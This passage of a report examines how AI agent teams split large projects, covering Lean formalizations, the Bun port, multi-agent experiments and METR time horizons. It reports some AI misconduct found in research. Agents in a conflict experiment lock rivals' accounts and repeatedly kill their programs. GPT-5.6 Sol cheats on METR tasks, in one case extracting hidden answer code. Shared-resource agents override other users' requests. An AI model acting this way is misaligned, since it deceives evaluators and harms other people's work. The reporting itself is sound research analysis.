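The lead's plan, in contrast, could have been small. By the rough formula for how many parts fit in an orchestrator's context, 60 statements at 2,000 tokens each take 120,000 tokens, and connections would add only 88,500 even if every pair were connected. Reports from the helpers would have been a bigger problem. If each of the 999 helpers had sent the lead one 2,000-token message, the lead would have received about 2 million tokens. The database could reduce this load because it let the lead look up the state of a task instead of receiving every report.

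It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the better model, because the team was also far larger and inherited some of the hardest planning from the first project. Much of an orchestrator's work in a formalization is choosing definitions and finding milestones that are true, provable and sufficient, and in August the agents had to do this themselves. The November run is good evidence that general tools can replace a specialized platform once somebody has written the top level of the plan, but weak evidence that one lead can plan for a thousand agents when given only a goal.

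Anthropic also ran into a hardware limit unrelated to context. When it ran 100 agents on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

### Finite simple groups and the Bun port

Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a 43.1-million-line formal version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists every finite simple group, and these are the building blocks of all finite groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

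People seem to have done more of the planning here. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, displays a blueprint with 108 milestones and describes it as the one Axiom gave the agents at the start, so the top-level division seems to have come before the agents' work. The site also credits 31 people as contributors, whereas in the August Fermat run people mostly just commented on priorities. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese press report, instead credits Axiom's AI system with splitting the proof into the 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

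The published proof was an inexact specification. Translating it into Lean exposed 34 noteworthy points where the formal proof had to depart from the published record, besides many minor errors. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification relies. According to Huxiu, a key claim in a 1986 proof of that theorem is false, and Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new result that closed the gap. Agents that relied on the published papers would have built on the false claim, but Lean rejected it.

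Axiom repeated the approach within days. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, published on November 4, covers a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages in about 16 million lines of Lean. The result is a library that other projects can import, rather than a single proof.

The Bun port is the main example from ordinary software. Bun is a program for running JavaScript. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. At ten tokens a line, the original code alone would fill more than five context windows of a million tokens each. A port is easier to plan than a new program of the same size because the old code already defines what each part does and how the parts connect. It is also easier to check, since the old and new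 versions should behave alike on the same input.

The table compares the three runs on the two proofs.

| Project | Who split the work | Where the project state lived | What checked the parts | Human steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August | The agents, following a published proof | Dependency graph and a shared plan | Lean, and other agents | Occasional comments on priorities |
| Fermat, November | Anthropic set 60 statements; the lead assigned the work | Git repository and database | Lean, and a grader on the main branch | None during the run |
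| Finite simple groups | Blueprint with 108 milestones, then smaller tasks | Blueprint and the Lean code | Lean | Staff directed the agents |

### What stood in for a planner's view

In the formula for an orchestrator's context, every connection between two parts uses some of that context. In formal mathematics, most connections use very little. An agent that uses a theorem needs to know only its statement, because the details of the proof can't affect whether the theorem holds. The agent also doesn't need to check that its use of the theorem is valid, because Lean rejects the step if a condition is missing.

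Ordinary code has interfaces too, but they specify less. The shop's stock function might accept an item and a quantity and return the number left. A subagent can't learn from that description that stock goes down at payment, so the checkout and the stock panel can both use the function correctly and still count each sale twice.

A formal proof also has one check that covers everything beneath it. If the final statement is the right one and Lean accepts the proof, no mistake in the 29,511 theorems below can matter. Anthropic's checkers confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. That statement is only a few lines long, but someone still has to read it. This is a bigger job for the classification, whose statement refers to eighteen infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. No single test covers the whole shop program, because each test covers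 only a case that somebody thought of.

Because Lean accepts any valid proof, the agents could also work wastefully. Two agents that prove the same lemma waste only tokens. Buzzard reports that the August code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, and Anthropic acknowledges that Mathlib would not accept it in its current form. The November proof of the same theorem uses a seventh of the code. That difference would matter to a customer, since somebody has to maintain a shop's code for years. Lean doesn't check for it, so these projects don't test whether an orchestrator can keep a large design tidy.

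All the large projects also started from work that people had already done: Wiles's argument, the papers on finite groups, the Stacks Project and Bun's Zig code. The agents knew from the start that a complete solution existed and roughly how it divided into parts. These projects show that a project can be larger than any one agent's context, but they provide much less evidence about how large a project one agent can divide when nobody has divided it before.

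### Agents that depend on one another

In 2025, Anthropic advised against using agent teams when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*. Experiments from 2026 show in more detail what goes wrong.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) begins with a job whose parts are independent. The researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that each searched an assigned section without communicating found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's flaws were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents. In the sections both groups covered, the two methods used similar numbers of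 tokens per flaw. The team found more by choosing where to look, and a flaw that one agent missed didn't harm the others' work.

The researchers then asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own machine, and the team shared a forum and a repository. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes merged into the main version fell steeply as the teams grew. Teams of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few of them. Many changes conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

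Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because the typical agent avoided working with others, writing nearly everything in its own files and leaving other agents' files alone. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. The coding-tool company Cursor saw similar avoidance when it ran agents without assigned roles. Those agents chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Cursor responded by adding a planner to lay out the approach and a lead agent to carry it through.

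Organizing the agents into a hierarchy didn't fix Anthropic's games. The researchers tried three prompts: one that only told the agents to form teams, one that named the teams to form, and one that made a single agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and every game was bad. None ran at a speed that suited people, and players could hardly understand the interfaces. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, but the experiment can't separate that from losing track of the parts. The November Fermat team had much the same hierarchy and succeeded. The most obvious differences are that it used a newer model and that each agent could check by computer whether its part was finished and correct.

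Anthropic had parallel Claude agents build a C compiler, and they ran into trouble when the work could no longer be split into independent parts. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. According to AI Engineer, this worked while the compiler was failing many unrelated tests, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system. Although neither the agents nor the shared record had changed, they all hit the same obstacle, duplicated one another's work and made conflicting changes. To address this, the team used GCC, an existing compiler, as a reliable reference for the agents to compare with.

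Contradictory instructions can do more damage than missing ones. In another of Anthropic's August experiments, three agents each had instructions to move the same program to a different language, and none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The researchers set up this conflict deliberately, but an orchestrator could create a milder one by accident, for example by forgetting an earlier decision and giving two subagents different rules for when stock goes down.

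### Several agents against one with all the facts

Splitting even a small amount of information among agents can do harm. Anthropic's August research included a "hidden profile" test, in which four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, but the facts each agent holds privately, taken together, show that the other option is better. The agents discuss the choice and then vote.

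A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 percent of the time, over 400 trials per model. Groups running other models were right only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the same way, because members settle on what everyone knows and don't press the facts that only they have. In the shop, the subagent that notices a negative stock count has a fact that the others don't.

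The group had no orchestrator to collect the reports, and one might have done better. But the result shows that a team can have the facts without their affecting its decision, even when they would fit easily in one context.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied a related situation, in which several people each have their own agent and the agents share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated environments, and in all four the group got worse results with separate agents than with one agent serving everyone. The people's requests compete only subtly and leave room for a good compromise, so the shortfall comes mostly from the agents failing to find it. The paper also compares teams whose agents can message one another with teams whose agents can't, and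 its benchmark covers 74 scenarios in three of the environments.

Some teams stalled as they grew. In others, agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. The remedies that worked differed between environments. Agents that shared a budget did better with a designated leader and clearly stated priorities. For food orders, Paliskara and colleagues had the harness block an agent from ordering until it had read its messages, which fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them did. The messages had been available all along, but a shared record helps little if an agent acts before reading it.

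These agents worked for different people, so the study doesn't show how well one orchestrator could split a single project. It does show an advantage of keeping related requests together, because an agent with everyone's requests in its context can see that two of them conflict, while separate agents have to ask each other to find out. That advantage should shrink as the requests multiply and the one agent's context fills, but the study used everyday tasks and didn't test this.

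### Projects without an exact specification

Agent teams have achieved much less on projects without an exact specification of the finished product. The games are the clearest failure. In a milder test, Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on Vibe Code Bench, where agents build applications. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked alone and as a team, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests higher reasoning effort as an alternative to a team. A single agent could evidently build these applications, so the result is little evidence about projects that are too large for one agent.

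The closest counterpart to the mathematical projects is a software product of about a million lines that OpenAI built in a matter of weeks, with Codex writing every line. OpenAI estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long. The product was new, so the agents had no existing program to copy or theorem to prove. OpenAI's engineers spent their time specifying what they wanted, designing the agents' environment and building ways for the agents to get feedback.

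The Fermat agents could take parts of their plan from a published proof. In OpenAI's project, people supplied the equivalent parts and kept doing so as the product grew. OpenAI describes human time and attention as the project's "one truly scarce resource". The million lines are good evidence that agents can write and connect a large amount of ordinary code under that kind of direction. They don't show what one AI orchestrator could have managed without it, because engineers were there to notice when two parts rested on different ideas of what the product should do.

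## Context or skill at long tasks: which limit binds first

The large agent-team projects of 2026 do not show whether an orchestrator planning alone would be limited first by usable context or by skill at long tasks. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of that skill, but it reflects both limits.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives an agent a set of software and research tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the set in January, with 228 tasks instead of 170. Models attempt each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

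chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. With h = 40 hours and b = 1, the model would complete two thirds of 20-hour tasks and one third of 80-hour tasks. METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In this example, that length is 10 hours.

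An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. An agent with a 40-hour horizon may finish a 40-hour task much faster than a person would, and it may not manage other kinds of work that take a person a week. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because of the models' poor visual perception.

### The figures in late 2026

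The table starts with METR's January estimates, which cover models up to Claude Opus 4.5. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For GPT-6 Astra, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information on METR's November 20 update, which added much longer tasks.

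| Model | 50 percent time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no robust figure | 11.3 to more than 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about one work week | not given |

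In January, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the newest data.

METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how it treats runs in which the model cheated. The horizon is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

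Even without cheating, the longest horizons are rough estimates. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Most human times in the November set are also estimates (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

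That update also included tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Dividing a project is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug, because no one can confirm that the division is good until the parts come together. An orchestrator's planning horizon is therefore probably shorter than the work week that GPT-6 Astra reaches on checkable tasks.

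### Why the score mixes the two limits

A task that takes a person longer usually takes an agent more steps, and every step adds text to its context. Suppose an agent completes half of its 100-step tasks. If every step carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, it will complete 25 percent of 200-step tasks. If the risk at each step instead grows in proportion to the length of the context, doubling the number of steps quadruples the accumulated risk, and the agent will complete 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, of 200-step tasks.

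| Steps | Same risk at every step | Risk grows with the context |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 84% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 6% |

So the shape of the decline could in principle reveal the cause if the tasks differed only in their number of steps. METR's tasks also differ in subject and difficulty, and averaging over them flattens the curve. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. A model can therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

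METR's January release doesn't report token counts, so it's unclear how full the agents' contexts were. Other long runs suggest that agents outgrow their windows within about a day. MiniMax M3 made 1,959 tool calls in its 24-hour attempt to speed up numerical code. If each call added 1,000 tokens, the full record would be nearly 2 million tokens, about twice M3's window. The helpers in the November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about 2 million tokens each. By contrast, Qwen3-Coder-Next's average prompt on the ordinary programming problems in SWE-rebench was probably only about 52,000 tokens.

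On the longest jobs, an agent has usually lost or summarized part of its history before it finishes. Its success depends on the quality of both its summaries and its reasoning, and a horizon score combines the two.

### An experiment with shortened histories

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a September 2026 study by Shubhra Mittal, an engineer at Microsoft AI, tried to separate the number of steps from the length of the context. It covers nine models and 10,664 runs. A program checks every answer, and three of the four kinds of task feed the model a series of operations:

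- In the ledger task, the model keeps several account balances up to date and reports one of them.
- In the reference task, it follows one variable through a series of assignments, with distractors in between.
- In the cipher task, it applies a series of edits to a short piece of text.

Mittal gave each model the same operations in three ways: one instruction per turn with the whole conversation in view, one per turn with a shortened history and a carried-over account of the current state, and all in a single prompt. The number of operations ranged from 2 to 32.

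Mittal measures the decline in success as a slope, the change in the log odds of success each time the number of operations doubled. The slope was −0.44 with the full history, so each doubling multiplied the odds by about 0.64. With the shortened history it was −0.69, which halves the odds. At these slopes, a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time on two operations would succeed 41 percent of the time on 32 operations with the full history and 20 percent with the shortened one. The single prompt started lower, but its slope of −0.40 was statistically indistinguishable from that of the full history. The full history gave the best results at every number of operations.

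Mittal concludes that agents fail because of the number of dependent steps they take, and that cutting the history to save money is likely to backfire. Mittal argues that if long contexts had caused the decline, shorter ones should have eased it.

In the fourth kind of task, the agent takes its own actions. It has to follow a hidden chain for a fixed number of links, and it can find each link only by inspecting the point before it. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

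| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 93 | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 7 | 13 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

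Every score is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs. With so few runs, chance could explain oddities such as Qwen2.5-7B doing better at 16 steps than at 4.

### Whether steps are the cause

The experiment provides some evidence that many dependent steps are hard in themselves. Thirty-two short instructions and replies probably total a few thousand tokens, so these models failed long before their windows filled. But the experiment can't show what happens in long contexts, and an orchestrator's context may hold hundreds of thousands of tokens.

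Shortening the history also removed the agent's earlier working, and Mittal acknowledges that the model loses "the scaffold of its own prior reasoning". Any harm from this loss would hide a benefit from the shorter context. A fairer test would replace the history with a complete and correct account of the current state, written by the program that checks the answers.

The single-prompt result shows that spreading the operations over many turns didn't cause the decline. It doesn't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of longer context, because a prompt with more operations is also longer.

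The models are small or old. The strongest, DeepSeek-V3 and the 70-billion-parameter open models, date from around the end of 2024, and the three proprietary ones are the cheap versions that companies sell for simple jobs. In 21 percent of the runs, a model wrote a reply that the program couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer runs. Such formatting mistakes are weak evidence of whether a late-2026 model can plan. The tasks are also synthetic, and Mittal compared the three kinds of history only on the tasks where the model doesn't choose its own actions.

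Mittal's arithmetic has a further problem. If an agent completes each step with probability r, independently of the others, it completes H steps with probability r^H. This geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal gives an average r of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 0.42 at eight steps and 0.24 at a hundred. But

0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02.

An agent needs a reliability of 0.90 per step to succeed 42 percent of the time at eight steps, but 0.986 to succeed 24 percent of the time at a hundred steps, so no single reliability fits both. Mittal may have made a separate projection for each combination and averaged the results, in which case a few nearly perfect combinations would keep the average high. But the paper describes projecting from the average reliability, which can't produce both results, so its figures for real-world success are best ignored.

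The stronger models also declined faster than the geometric curve predicts. Qwen2.5-72B scored 87 percent at eight steps, which implies about 76 percent at 16, but it scored 13 percent. Mittal likewise finds that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. This fall isn't necessarily an effect of the growing context, because a wrong balance early in a ledger makes every later balance wrong. Accuracy would therefore fall towards the end even if the model made no new mistakes.

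### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one factor at a time. The table omits cases where capping the context window also removes facts the agent needs, because both explanations then predict lower success.

| Change | If usable context is the limit | If skill at long tasks is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the window but keep the relevant facts in it | Success rises, most of all on the longest tasks | Little change |
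| Add dependent steps and keep the length fixed | Little change | Success falls |
| Add irrelevant text and keep the steps fixed | Success falls | Little change |
| Supply a complete and correct shared record | The agent can finish larger projects | Little change |

Some experiments come close to these tests, though few were designed to. Salle and colleagues started compaction earlier, which in effect capped the context window. This made no measurable difference to Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which suggests that context length wasn't limiting them on those tasks. However, the extra room could have held more useful facts while making them harder to use, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

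On GraphWalks, Claude Mythos 5 scored lower on multi-step search than on finding direct links, by about 9 points at 256,000 tokens and 18 points at a million. The larger graph may account for part of the wider gap at a million tokens. If an orchestrator behaves similarly, neither limit simply binds first, because its skill at multi-step work will fall as its context fills.

The best evidence on the shared record is LOCA-bench. At the largest size, Qwen3.8-Max scored about 21 points higher when it could search its full history with code than when it relied on summaries, while Kimi K2.7 failed most tasks even with the better harness. Context seems to have limited Qwen, and lack of skill seems to have limited Kimi. The binding limit evidently depends on the model, so a finding about one model may not hold for another.

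Mittal argues most directly that skill binds first. Ngo's doubts about models' coherence over time and Cotra's about dividing projects also point to a limit that a longer window wouldn't remove. Work on travel planning supports them. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which GPT-4 produced acceptable itineraries only 0.6 percent of the time, though it satisfied individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10 percent, and reasoning models with external programs that checked the plans reached about 65 percent. The constraints on a trip of a few days take up little text, so the difficulty was mostly in satisfying them together.

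Albayaydh and colleagues, by contrast, treat the build-up of context as a separate bottleneck from planning and tool use. They cite a 2026 study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results. The researchers blamed a "context ceiling", beyond which more reasoning stops helping because the agent's working memory is full, and a "verification gap", meaning that an agent can't reliably tell which of its attempts succeeded. The verification gap is a failure of skill, so even this study supports both explanations.

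Data from inside AI companies suggests that many failures happen on jobs too short for an agent to build up a long history. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal, those internal horizons were about 16 and 9 minutes of human work. A job that takes a person 15 minutes is seldom long enough for an agent to fill its context with its own actions.

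But an employee's request may depend on a large codebase, and reading that code can fill much of the context before the work starts. The estimates on METR's scale are also extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. And some of the employees' requests may have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. The gap supports the claim that real work is messier than benchmark tasks more than it supports any claim about either limit.

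### Choosing what to remember as a skill

Context and skill at long tasks may not be separate limits. People who run year-long projects do not remember every meeting. Good managers write down the decisions that will matter and know where to find the rest. An agent with a nearly full context has to make the same choices, so if it loses a fact it needed, it chose badly. On this view, failures that seem to come from a shortage of context come from poor skill at long tasks, which horizon scores already measure.

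The compaction experiments give this objection some support, because Opus 4.6's summaries kept far more of the standing rules than GPT-5.3-Codex's did, although both models had the same amount of room.

An agent's memory can improve while its other abilities stay the same. AdaCoM's context manager nearly doubled Kimi K2's accuracy without changing the model, so Kimi K2 could evidently reason about far more of the questions than it answered with its full history. Tirmazi and colleagues also proved a minimum summary length, which means some losses are unavoidable however skilled the agent is.

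Even an orchestrator that has kept the right information may overlook it when reading. The online shop's orchestrator may have all 2,000 decisions in its notes and still miss the one that a new request conflicts with. If it notices the conflict when given only the ten relevant decisions but misses it when given all 2,000, the cause is the length of the text.

The reply is weaker for orchestrators than for search agents, though, because an orchestrator's planning includes guessing how the project will change. So its failure is mostly one of skill if it left something out of its notes, while context is the more likely cause if it overlooked something the notes contain.

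### What a single agent's score implies about a team

If skill is the limit, a single agent's horizon also limits the projects its team can handle, because planning the work and combining the results is itself a long task. Cotra guesses that dividing up a six-month project takes two months, a third as long as doing it. If the same ratio held for smaller projects, an orchestrator with a 40-hour horizon could plan about 120 hours of human work and succeed half of the time. A team would work faster than a single agent, but it could take on projects only about three times as large. If planning took a tenth as long as the project, the limit would be 400 hours. The ratio therefore matters as much as the horizon, and nobody has measured it for AI orchestrators.

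On the same assumptions, horizon scores would also give a forecast. Two months is nearly nine work weeks, a little over three doublings of a one-week horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model could plan the six-month project half the time about 11 months after GPT-6 Astra's score, in the autumn of 2027. The forecast is uncertain because METR's trend comes mostly from checkable tasks. If judgment improves more slowly, planning will too, and a horizon score will overstate what the model can do as an orchestrator.

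If context is the limit, a single agent's score understates what a team can do. The agent fails on long tasks partly because its own record has grown too long, while subagents start with short ones. The team is limited instead by the orchestrator's context, which must hold the subagents' reports and the connections between parts. The rough formula for that limit allowed 58 fully connected parts in 200,000 tokens. If each part were a 40-hour task, the project would take 2,320 hours, more than a year of one person's work.

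But a model with a 40-hour horizon completes only half of tasks that long. An orchestrator that can recognize a failed part will need about two attempts at each, which costs money but doesn't reduce the size of project the team can complete. If it can't recognize failures, it will almost certainly accept at least one bad part. Even if each part were right 99 percent of the time, all 58 would be right only 56 percent of the time. The team's advantage over a single agent therefore depends on tests or proofs that catch the failures, as it did for the teams that wrote mathematics in Lean.

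If context is what limits agents, a better harness or a more reliable shared record could raise a team's capacity without a new model. METR's figures would not show that gain, because they come from a standard harness. If skill is the limit, the gain would have to come from training, and the figure to track would be a model's horizon on work that is hard to check.
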